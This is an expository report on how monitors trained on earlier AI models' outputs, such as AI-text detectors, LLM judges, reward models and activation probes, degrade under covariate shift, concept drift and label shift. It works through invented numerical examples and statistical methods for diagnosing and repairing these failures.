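# Covariate shift and concept drift in monitors trained on earlier AI models

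## What these monitors are and how their data can shift

A monitor is an automatic system that classifies or scores what an AI model produces or computes. Journals run monitors to find manuscripts that a language model wrote. AI companies run them to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, to grade answers, and to produce scores for training other models. Developers usually build a monitor by collecting outputs or internal states from the AI models they have at the time, labeling each example, and fitting a classifier. The same monitor is later used on newer AI models.

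Many monitors get much worse when a newer model replaces the one they were trained on. The newer model may produce material of a kind that was rare in the training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. Or the clues that the monitor relies on may no longer go with the same labels, which is concept drift. Both can happen at once. A monitor can also make more mistakes at its chosen decision threshold while still ranking examples as well as before. In this report, the *generator* is the AI model whose outputs a monitor reads, and a *frozen* monitor is one that its operators leave unchanged while they replace or update the generator.

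### Four kinds of monitor

A text classifier takes only text as input. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language-model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model, to label each abstract "human-written" or "AI-rewritten". The input is the abstract, cut off after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

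A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that receive a question and two responses and decide which response is better, sometimes after writing an explanation. The questions have known answers, and exactly one response in each pair is correct, so each verdict can be checked as right or wrong.

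A reward model also compares answers, but it gives each answer a number. Developers fit those numbers to people's recorded preferences, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets out:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or about a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Developers mainly use a reward model to train another model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

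The fourth kind of monitor, the activation probe, is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the activations at a prompt's last token, including one that predicts whether the prompt is harmful and another that predicts whether it contains personal information. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for cyber-offensive prompts, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

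### Why the training data come from earlier models

Text classifiers are trained on earlier models because nobody has a collection of a new generator's outputs on the day it comes out, yet people start to submit text written with it. Nakajima and Mizuno treat a detector trained only on a vendor's past versions as the common situation in practice. *SnapJudge* (2026), which describes a detector for math-heavy scientific text, was still being written when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared. The budget covered only 269 new training passages from the first model and 881 from the second.

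Outputs are not much help without labels. A judge needs labels showing which of two answers is correct, and a reward model needs labels showing which answer people prefer. Collecting these labels takes time and money, and cheaper substitutes introduce their own errors.

Using a reward model also makes its training data outdated. Developers collect preferences on answers from one version of the policy and then train the policy against the reward model's scores, which changes how it answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the policy as moving further and further from the version that supplied the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the old answers and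 on the new ones. Styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons can become common in the optimised policy's answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

A probe can go out of date even when no new model is released. Companies routinely compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it for a customer, and the same prompt then produces different activations. A text classifier can still take the changed model's text as input, but as Duan points out, a probe depends on how one version of the model arranges its internal representations.

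### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

Write X for whatever the monitor takes as input and Y for the true label. The data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which says how often each input occurs together with each label. Probability theory allows two ways to split it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be factored in two ways. The first multiplies P(X), how often each input occurs, by P(Y|X), the chance that an input carries each label. The second multiplies P(Y), how often each label occurs, by P(X|Y), how inputs are distributed within each class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

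In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. Michel gives the example of slurs that minority speakers have reclaimed. The same words may be abusive from one speaker and friendly from another, and a classifier given only the words cannot distinguish the two uses. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, as when an illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

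A hypothetical journal receives 1,000 abstracts, and its monitor flags every abstract that contains a certain stock phrase. At first, 500 abstracts contain the phrase, and a language model wrote 400 of them. A language model also wrote 100 of the 500 abstracts without the phrase. The monitor therefore has a true-positive rate (the share of AI-written abstracts it flags) of 80% and a false-positive rate (the share of human-written abstracts it flags) of 20%. The cases that follow change one part of this example at a time.

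| Case | Abstracts with the phrase | AI share among those with it | AI share among those without it | AI share overall | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 80% | 20% | 32% | 50% | 6% | 80% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Label shift | 32% | 50% | 6% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

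For the covariate shift, suppose the journal starts to receive more papers from a field where the phrase is rare. The phrase still indicates the same thing, and flagging it is still the best rule. But the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 50%, so a lower true-positive rate cannot by itself show that the relation between phrase and label has changed. Accuracy holds up here only because the rule was already right for both kinds of abstract. A real monitor learns P(Y|X) from a finite sample and learns it badly where it had few examples. If most of the new inputs fall in that region, accuracy drops too.

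As an example of concept drift, suppose a new generator avoids the phrase while human authors pick it up from their reading. The phrase is as common as before, but it now indicates a human author, so the monitor does worse than chance.

In the last row, fewer authors use a language model. Both error rates stay the same, but half of the flagged abstracts are now by humans, up from a fifth. P(Y|X) has changed here as well, so label shift meets the literal definition of concept drift. It deserves a separate name because the change follows entirely from the new class shares. An analyst who knows those shares can multiply the old odds by the change in class odds, without relearning what the phrase indicates. For an abstract with the phrase, the old odds that a language model wrote it were 4 to 1, and the class odds have fallen from 1 to 1/4, so the new odds are even.

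### A term with several meanings

The term "concept drift" is older than language models. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, used it to describe the problem of a learner that must decide, when a prediction fails, whether the failure is noise or a sign that the concept has started to change. Other terms came later. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) treats covariate shift separately from "prior probability shift", another name for label shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, without lasting success.

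The main disagreement is over how broadly to define concept drift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the whole joint distribution P(X, Y), so any change in that distribution is concept drift. They call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift" and list "prior probability shift" as a synonym, though Storkey and Michel use that phrase to mean something else. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, also define concept drift broadly. They call a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) alone "actual" drift. A reader who moves between these papers can easily mistake a result about new inputs for one about a new relation between inputs and outputs.

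The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" in the narrow sense of a change in P(Y|X), and the sections below do the same. However, whether P(Y|X) has changed depends on which features make up X.

### Scores, thresholds and ranking

Most monitors return a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the monitor flags the case. The threshold determines the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates, which together are called its operating point. When false alarms are a serious problem, operators choose the threshold to limit the false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno set their thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of 30,925 human-written abstracts held out from training. It is hard to catch most true cases at such a low false-positive rate. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation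 Probes* (2025) found only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Suppose three AI-written texts score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, and three human-written texts score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The AI-written text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.55, the monitor catches two of the three AI-written texts and flags none of the human-written ones.

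Now a change in the inputs adds 0.15 to every score. The AI-written texts score 0.95, 0.75 and 0.60, and the human-written ones 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25. The order is the same, so AUROC is still 8/9. But the threshold of 0.55 now catches all three AI-written texts and flags one of the three human-written texts, which raises the false-positive rate from zero to 33%. Moving the threshold to 0.70 restores the original performance. If the change had instead taken 0.40 off the original scores of the AI-written texts alone, they would score higher than the human-written texts in only three of the nine pairs, and no threshold could restore the original performance.

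A small drop in AUROC can also hide a large drop in the share of positives caught at a low false-positive rate, because the threshold there depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. Duan reports that after model updates, the AUROC of the probe that detects high-stakes prompts fell by a median of 0.014, while the share of positives it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

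A monitor is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 60% of the texts scoring 0.60 are AI-written. Adding 0.15 to every score breaks calibration, because those texts now score 0.75 but still only about 60% of them are AI-written. (Researchers also use "calibrating a threshold" to mean choosing a threshold that gives a desired false-positive rate.) Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect how a reward model compares two answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores.

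### Why the cause matters for the repair

If only P(X) has changed, the old labels are still correct, but too few of them cover the inputs that are now common. The classical remedy, which Michel traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000, gives each old example an importance weight equal to the ratio of the new input density to the old. In the journal's covariate shift, abstracts with the phrase fell from 50% to 20% of the total, so they get a weight of 20/50, or 0.4, and the others get 80/50, or 1.6. The old counts of 400 AI-written and 100 human-written abstracts with the phrase become 160 and 40, and the 100 and 400 without it become 160 and 640. These match the new counts without any new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* applies the same idea to reward models, retraining them on the old preferences with new weights as the policy changes. The method needs overlap between the inputs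 that the earlier and later generators produce, because weighting can't add kinds of text that are absent from the old data.

Reweighting does not correct the journal's concept drift. The phrase is as common as before, so every weight equals 1 and the reweighted data are identical to the old data. They give an estimated true-positive rate of 80%, when the real rate is 40%. Adding more old abstracts would make that wrong estimate more precise. Only labels from the new period help here, and old labels for the same inputs may have to be discarded.

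A successful repair does not always show whether the problem was covariate shift or concept drift. *SnapJudge* reports that when new passages were added, making up about 1.5% of the training data, its text detector's catch rate on mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra rose from 27% to 65% in a single training run. Newly labelled examples both fill gaps in coverage and correct a relation that has changed, so we would expect this improvement in either case.

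## Why the kind of shift depends on what the monitor reads

Most monitors use only part of the information that determines the label. A detector may truncate a long text after 512 tokens, a keyword filter checks for one phrase, and a probe reads a vector of activations instead of the prompt that produced it. If Z is the features a monitor reads and W is the relevant information it misses, the complete input is X = (Z, W). A new generator can cause covariate shift in X and concept drift in Z at the same time.

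### How a missing feature turns covariate shift into concept drift

Many complete inputs look identical to the monitor because they share a value of Z. The chance of the label Y given Z is an average over all of them:

P(Y|Z) = Σ_w P(Y|Z, w) P(w|Z)

Here P(Y|Z, w) is the relation between the complete input and the label, and P(w|Z) is how common each complete input is among those that look the same. Suppose a new generator changes the second term but not the first. For complete inputs, that is covariate shift. For Z, the chance of the label changes by

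P_new(Y|Z) − P_old(Y|Z) = Σ_w P(Y|Z, w) [P_new(w|Z) − P_old(w|Z)]

which is usually not zero. Anyone who sees only Z and the labels will find that the same features now go with different labels, and that is concept drift.

In an invented example, a monitor checks whether a chatbot's output contains a refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that". Some outputs contain the phrase but then answer the request. Reviewers who read the full outputs judge 90% of these harmful, and none of the outputs that stop at the refusal. The share of outputs with the phrase that go on to answer is 2% with the old generator and 20% with the new one.

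| Per 10,000 outputs with a refusal phrase | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the refusal | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Go on to answer | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmful | 180 | 1,800 |
| P(harmful given the phrase) | 1.8% | 18% |

The reviewers judge full texts by the same rule in both columns, but outputs with a refusal phrase are now harmful ten times as often. There would be no concept drift for a monitor that also checked whether the output goes on to answer, because 90% of the outputs that do and 0% of those that don't are harmful, both before and after.

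Whether importance weighting corrects the estimate also depends on which variables the weights use. Weights computed from Z alone give every old output with the phrase the same weight, so the estimated harmful share stays at 1.8%. Weights computed from Z and W multiply the outputs that go on to answer by 20/2, or 10, and the others by 80/98, or about 0.82. The 180 harmful outputs then count as 1,800 out of 10,000, which gives the correct share of 18%. This method needs no new labels for harm, but it does need a record of which outputs go on to answer, for both generators. It would also fail if the old generator had never answered after a refusal phrase, because there would be no such outputs to reweight.

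With only two groups, the drift is the difference between their harm rates times the change in the share of one group: (0.90 − 0) × (0.20 − 0.02), or 16.2 percentage points. So a missing feature does no damage if it makes no difference to the label once Z is known, or if its mix within each value of Z stays put. (With more than two groups, changes can also cancel.)

P(Y|Z) can also stay stable when the rule has changed. If the company loosened its rubric at the same time, so that reviewers judged only 9% of the answering outputs harmful, the new generator would produce 180 harmful outputs per 10,000, the same number as before. The monitor's features would not reveal that both the mix and the rule had changed.

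Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the same expression for a medical model trained at one hospital and used at another, where the missing feature is a patient's subgroup, such as an income group. They point out that collecting more data does not remove the error, because it comes from assuming covariate shift. Their setting is narrower than the one above, because they assume that only the sizes of the subgroups change and that everything about the patients within each subgroup stays the same. The refusal example requires only that the relationship between the complete output and the label stay the same, so the new generator can write its answers in any style.

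### Ratings of the full text

The clearest case of covariate shift among monitors occurs when reviewers rate answers by applying a fixed rubric to the full text. The rating depends only on the text and the rubric, so it doesn't matter which model generated the answer. A new generator changes the distribution of texts, but P(Y|X) stays the same as long as the monitor's input X is the full text.

A covariate shift becomes concept drift if the rubric changes, because the same input can then require a different label. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform, after which a taxpayer with the same attributes may no longer count as compliant. Similarly, when a company rewrites its policy on medical advice, its old labels may no longer be correct.

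The shift also stops being a covariate shift if the rating depends on something outside the text. For example, an answer about a country's current president can be correct on one date and wrong on another, and a request for exploit code may be acceptable only if the user has permission to test the system. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, use the established term "hidden context" for information that helps determine the label but lies outside the observed features (W in the notation above).

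The kind of shift depends on the input in other fields too. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because good human labels are consistent from one image to another, while changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data, where variables are often missing. A judge that reads a whole answer resembles an image classifier, while a keyword filter is closer to a model using a table with missing columns, since it ignores most of the answer.

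A frozen monitor can fail on inputs that were rare in its training data even if P(Y|X) is stable, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*.

A neural classifier reads the whole text but reduces it to a single score, and the operator acts on that score. Two texts that score 0.6 may differ in ways that affect the label, so the score is itself a Z that omits much of the text's information. If a new generator's texts at 0.6 are mostly fine, while the old generator's were mostly harmful, P(Y|score) has changed even though P(Y|full text) has not. An analyst who looks only at scores will then report concept drift, although the monitor's raters and rubric never changed.

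### Authorship

A detector of AI-written text predicts a different sort of label. No rater decides that an abstract is AI-written by applying a rubric to it. The label records where the text came from. Let π be the share of texts that an AI wrote, f(x) the probability that the generator produces text x, and h(x) the probability that a human author does. Bayes' rule gives

P(AI|x) = π f(x) / [π f(x) + (1 − π) h(x)]

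A new generator replaces f with a different distribution. Even if π and h stay the same, P(AI|x) changes for every text that humans write and that the old and new generators produce at different rates.

The journal from the previous section, where half of the 1,000 abstracts are AI-written, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a new generator uses the stock phrase in 10% of its abstracts, where the old one used it in 80%, while human authors' use of the phrase and the share of AI-written abstracts stay the same.

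| | With the phrase: AI | With the phrase: human | P(AI) with the phrase | P(AI) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| New generator | 50 | 100 | 33% | 53% |

The phrase came to mean something else even though the human authors did nothing differently. The number of abstracts containing the phrase fell from 500 to 150, so P(X) changed too.

*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025), which introduced the GenDrift-30K dataset of human and machine text, calls generator change "a form of covariate shift". However, its formal set-up assumes that the distribution of human text is roughly stable and that the distribution of machine text depends on the generator. By Bayes' rule, P(AI|x) must then change wherever the two kinds of text overlap. Under the definition used here, generator change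 is therefore concept drift together with a change in P(X).

The claim that a change of generator is covariate shift can be defended in two ways. The first is to use the term loosely. Webb and colleagues call any change in P(X) "covariate drift" and reserve "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(Y|X) stays fixed, and a change of generator is certainly covariate drift in the broader sense. The second is to assume that human and AI text never overlap. Every text then has a P(AI|x) of 0 or 1, and a new generator doesn't change those values if it produces only text that no human would write. But when a detector makes mistakes on familiar generators, the two classes usually overlap in the features it uses, and P(AI|x) changes where they overlap.

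Someone who believes the problem is covariate shift will weight the old abstracts to match how common the phrase is now, giving abstracts with the phrase a weight of 0.3 and the others 1.7. In the weighted data, 80% of abstracts with the phrase are still AI-written, when the true figure is 33%, and the overall AI share is 29% instead of 50%. Replacing the old AI abstracts with samples from the new generator, and keeping the human ones, does work. The new samples don't need a rater, because whoever prompted the model knows who wrote the text, but the prompts need to be like the ones real authors use.

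Kristanto and colleagues also cite a standard bound on a detector's error on new data. The bound is the sum of the error on the old data, a measure of the distance between the old and new distributions, and a term λ, the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that a single classifier of the chosen type can reach. They attribute poor performance to the distance, but in the journal example λ is large too. If the classifier can use only the stock phrase, the best single rule for both periods is still to flag abstracts that contain it. That rule has an error of 20% on the old abstracts and 55% on the new ones, so λ is 0.75. More features might lower λ if some of them separate human text from the output of both generators.

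The AI-generated text in a journal's submissions usually comes from several generators, so f is a weighted average of their distributions. If authors switch from one chatbot to another, f changes even if no company has released a new model. The missing feature in this case is which generator an author used.

### Which way the cause runs

Ratings and authorship behave differently because the text determines its rating, whereas authorship determines the text. Schölkopf and colleagues call it causal prediction when a model predicts an effect from its cause, as with ratings, and anticausal prediction when it predicts a cause from its effect, as with authorship. Their example of an anticausal task is recognizing handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

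Their argument rests on the assumption that the process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. The kind of shift to expect therefore depends on whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

| | What can change by itself | What happens to P(Y given X) |
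|---|---|---|
| Text determines the label (rating) | The mix of texts | Stays the same: covariate shift |
| | The rubric | Changes: concept drift |
| Label determines the text (authorship) | The share of AI-written texts | Changes by a known formula: label shift |
| | How the AI writes | Changes: concept drift |

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the general rule that we should expect a conditional distribution to stay invariant only in the causal direction.

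Whether the text causes the label or the reverse depends on how the labels were collected, which the task's name may not reveal. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) makes this point about intent classification. The intent causes the text if writers state their intent before writing, but the text causes the label if other people later read it and annotate the intent they perceive. Two monitors for dangerous prompts could therefore read the same words and face different kinds of shift. Suppose one predicts whether a reviewer would call a prompt a request for attack code, and the other predicts whether the user plans an attack. When attackers learn to phrase their requests more innocently, the first monitor faces covariate shift, because the prompts are unfamiliar but reviewers would still label any given prompt the same way. The second faces concept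 drift, because the relation between wording and plan has changed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that causal direction matters for language tasks. Jin and colleagues collected published results on domain adaptation, in which a developer takes a model trained on one kind of data and adjusts it with a few labeled examples of another. Adaptation should work better in causal tasks, where the underlying relation carries over. The average gain was 5.18 across 22 causal tasks and 1.26 across 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). But the gains on causal tasks had a standard deviation of 6.57, larger than their mean, and Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias and unequal research effort may have inflated the difference. None of the tasks they describe involved a monitor and a replaced generator, so the result supports the general theory more than it supports any forecast about a particular detector.

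The assumption of independent mechanisms can also fail in a company that runs monitors. If a new model produces an unforeseen kind of answer, the policy team may amend the rubric to deal with it. The mix of texts and the rubric then change together.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues build causal direction into their definitions, allowing the term "covariate shift" only where inputs cause labels. Webb and colleagues doubt that this is useful, because in many real tasks some features cause the label, others result from it, and others share a cause with it. Many learners use only the correlations anyway. That objection to the definitions seems right, but causal direction is still a good guide to which change to suspect first. An analyst can use it that way while defining the shifts by their probabilities.

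### Internal states

Activation probes fit neither pattern neatly. Take a probe that predicts whether a prompt is harmful according to a fixed rubric. The prompt determines the label, and the prompt together with the model's weights determines the activations. The activations don't cause the label and the label doesn't cause them. They go together only because both depend on the prompt. Writing a for the activation vector and v for the version of the model,

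P_v(Y|a) = Σ_x P(Y|x) P_v(x|a)

where the sum runs over prompts x. The first factor is the rubric, which stays the same. The second says which prompts lead to the vector a, and it depends on the version. After an update, the same vector can come from different prompts, so it can go with a different label even if users send exactly the same prompts as before.

Souza and colleagues describe the simplest case of this kind, in which every example moves by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2 (invented numbers), and an update then adds 2 to every score. A score of 2 used to be typical of a harmful prompt and is now typical of a harmless one. As with the text scores in the previous section, raising the threshold restores the old performance.

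So concept drift can be easy to correct even when it affects every input. Here, someone has to run the same prompts through the old and new versions to see how far the scores have moved, but nobody has to label the prompts again, since the rubric and the prompts are unchanged.

An update can also move activations into a region that the old model's never reached. For example, the old model might mark harmful prompts with a high value in one coordinate, while the new model marks them with a high value in another that used to stay near zero. The old data contain no vectors like the new ones, so they provide no estimate of P(Y|a) there, and it makes little sense to ask whether that relation has changed. The problem for the full vector is therefore a lack of overlap. The probe's score, however, can still undergo concept drift. A probe that uses only the first coordinate now gives harmful and harmless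 prompts the same low score, so a low score is no longer evidence that a prompt is harmless.

### Is concept drift only a missing feature?

Concept drift vanished from the refusal example once the monitor could see whether the output went on to answer. One could object that it might always vanish if the monitor read enough, in which case "concept drift" describes a defect in the features and nothing in the world. Souza and colleagues come close to this view, attributing cases in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) does not to changes in the hidden context. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) similarly cautions that an analyst can interpret a changed conditional distribution as a changed process only after accounting for the variables relevant to that process, and datasets often lack some of them.

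The objection is useful to anyone investigating a failure. Before concluding that a rule has changed, they should look for a feature the monitor doesn't read that would explain the apparent change. For example, the refusal monitor's operators should check whether an output continues after the refusal, if they can.

It is a much weaker reason to drop the concept, because a deployed monitor can use only the features it has, and whether its predictions are right depends on P(Y|Z). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) lists privacy rules, measurement errors and limits on data collection as reasons why relevant variables go unrecorded. It also shows why the shifts so often occur together. If an unobserved factor influences both the inputs and the label, a change in that factor alone can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) together.

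An analyst can always eliminate concept drift by adding the right feature, but this may not help. Suppose the analyst adds the generator's version number to Z. The relation between text and authorship is fixed for each version, so P(Y|Z, version) never changes, and the arrival of version 2 is formally pure covariate shift. But the old data contain no AI-written examples from version 2, and no weighting can create them, so the operators need the same new examples as before.

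A feature that the monitor cannot read in use can sometimes still help if developers recorded it during training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider a subgroup of this kind, which may be defined by sensitive demographic data. Developers can fit a separate relation between inputs and labels for each subgroup, estimate the new subgroup shares from unlabeled inputs, and combine the relations in the new proportions. The estimate works only if inputs within each subgroup look the same as before. Hospitals may come close to meeting this condition, but a new generator that also writes in a new style would violate it.

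Another option is to give the monitor a stand-in for the missing feature. In a small regression experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls, because a hidden factor differs between environments. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, corrects the direction, and adding a variable correlated with the hidden factor improves predictions further. For the refusal monitor, the average length of outputs that contain the phrase might serve as a stand-in, since an output that goes on to answer is usually longer than a bare refusal. How well this worked would depend on whether length was related to answering in the same way in the new generator's outputs as in the old one's.

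## Statistical methods that divide a performance drop between the two causes

When reviewers have labeled outputs from both the old and the new generator, several statistical methods can estimate how many percentage points of the increase in a frozen monitor's error rate come from covariate shift and how many come from concept drift. These methods can give different answers for the same data, mainly because the two can make each other worse.

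This section uses an invented example in which a monitor flags harmful outputs and reviewers check its verdicts. Type A outputs are plain prose, and type B outputs contain code.

| | Share of old outputs | Error on old outputs | Share of new outputs | Error on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (prose) | 80% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Type B (code) | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| All outputs | 100% | 8% | 100% | 22.5% |

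The monitor's error rate rises by 14.5 points because the new generator writes much more code, which was always harder for the monitor, and because the monitor now gets a larger share of that code wrong. The methods below compare error rates for each kind of input instead of comparing P(Y|X) directly. A frozen monitor always gives the same verdict on the same complete input, so its error rate on that input can change only if P(Y|X) changes.

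### Importance weighting and the harm done by covariate shift

Importance weighting estimates what the monitor's error rate would have been if only the mix of outputs had changed. Prose fell from 80% to 30% of outputs, so each old prose output gets a weight of 30/80, or 0.375. Each old code output gets a weight of 70/20, or 3.5. The error rate in the weighted data is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. The actual rate on new outputs is 22.5%, so the change in mix cannot explain the whole increase.

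Weighting makes estimates noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here, the 1,000 old outputs have an effective sample size of about 390, because 200 code outputs now carry 70% of the total weight.

Developers can also retrain a monitor on the weighted data, but this doesn't always help. If some code is ambiguous even to an ideal monitor, a generator that writes more of it will cause more errors whatever the developers do. Shimodaira's (2000) *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* is the classic work on the avoidable errors. The central issue is whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X).

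*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why weighting is unnecessary when the model is correctly specified. At any single input, the true parameters give the lowest expected log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the label that occurs. They are therefore the best parameters for every mix of inputs, and unweighted training on the old data approaches them as the amount of data grows.

A misspecified monitor trades accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others. Suppose a monitor can apply only one threshold to all outputs, and the best threshold is 0.5 for prose and 0.3 for code. If 80% of the old outputs are prose, training on them will produce a threshold near 0.5. Weighting the old outputs to match the new generator's larger share of code moves the threshold toward 0.3, which suits the new generator better.

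Even a correctly specified monitor does badly where it had too few training examples. Weighting helps much less with this problem, since it makes each old code output count 3.5 times without adding new ones. Lack of data is probably the more common problem for large neural classifiers, which can represent very complicated relations, while misspecification is more plausible for a linear probe.

In practice nobody knows the shares of every kind of text, so the analyst has to estimate the weights. Estimating the old and new densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, because density estimation is a hard problem. A common alternative is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. If its training data contain equal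 numbers of each and it gives an input a probability π of being new, the importance weight is π/(1 − π). For a code output, π is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78, which gives the same weight of 3.5 as before.

### Why the order of the changes matters

The remaining 7 points look like the contribution of concept drift, but that figure depends on having changed the mix first. The example has four possible combinations of mix and error rates:

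| | Old error rates within each type | New error rates within each type |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| New mix | 15.5% | 22.5% |

If an analyst changes the mix first, the rate rises from 8.0% to 15.5%, and then to 22.5% when the relation changes, which attributes 7.5 points to the mix and 7.0 to the relation. If the analyst changes the relation first, the rate rises to 10.0% and then to 22.5%, which attributes 2.0 points to the relation and 12.5 to the mix. Concept drift therefore accounts for almost half of the increase in the first calculation and about a seventh in the second.

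The two results differ by 5 points, which is the rise in the share of code (50 points) multiplied by the rise in the error rate on code (10 points). Those 5 points exist only because both changes happened, so more data would not show which change they belong to. Averaging the two orders splits them equally, which brings the totals to 10.0 points for the mix and 4.5 for the relation.

Changing the mix first gives the more useful number for an operator choosing a repair. The new generator will keep writing code, and 7.0 points is how much the error rate would fall if the monitor regained its earlier accuracy on code.

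### Comparing the generators on inputs they share

A further difficulty arises when some inputs come almost entirely from one generator. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates only over a shared distribution S, which concentrates on inputs that are common in both datasets. Write R_old(x) and R_new(x) for the monitor's error rate on input x in each period, and E for an average over the distribution in the subscript. The increase in errors then has three parts:

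- **harder familiar inputs:** E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]
- **changed relation:** E_S[R_new − R_old]
- **unfamiliar inputs:** E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new]

The parts always add up to the total increase. The parts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs both measure covariate shift. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between those two can be somewhat arbitrary.

They define S by giving each input a density proportional to pq/(p + q), where p is its old density and q its new one. This density is large only when both p and q are large. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.3/1.1 = 0.218 for prose and 0.2 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.156 for code. Scaling these values to add up to 100% makes S 58.4% prose and 41.6% code.

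On this mix, the monitor's error rate is 11.2% with the old error rates and 15.4% with the new ones. The increase from 8% to 22.5% therefore consists of 3.2 percentage points from harder familiar inputs, 4.2 from the changed relation and 7.1 from unfamiliar inputs.

S can also be defined by taking the smaller of p and q for each input, which gives a mix of 60% prose and 40% code and changes the three parts to 3.0, 4.0 and 7.5 points. Another definition uses p + q but excludes any input for which the smaller density divided by the larger is below a cutoff. For code, that ratio is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. A cutoff of 0.2 therefore keeps code in S and attributes 4.5 points to the changed relation, while a cutoff of 0.3 leaves only prose and attributes zero. Cai and colleagues object to using this definition in practice because the cutoff is arbitrary. They report that their qualitative conclusions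 were not very sensitive to the choice of S.

To estimate the parts, the analyst trains a domain classifier, then weights each old example in proportion to q/(p + q) and each new one in proportion to p/(p + q). Before rescaling, these weights never exceed 1, whereas the ordinary importance weight q/p has no upper limit.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answer. In one experiment, they left education out of a model trained on West Virginia data and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. In two others, they trained the model on data with too many young people.

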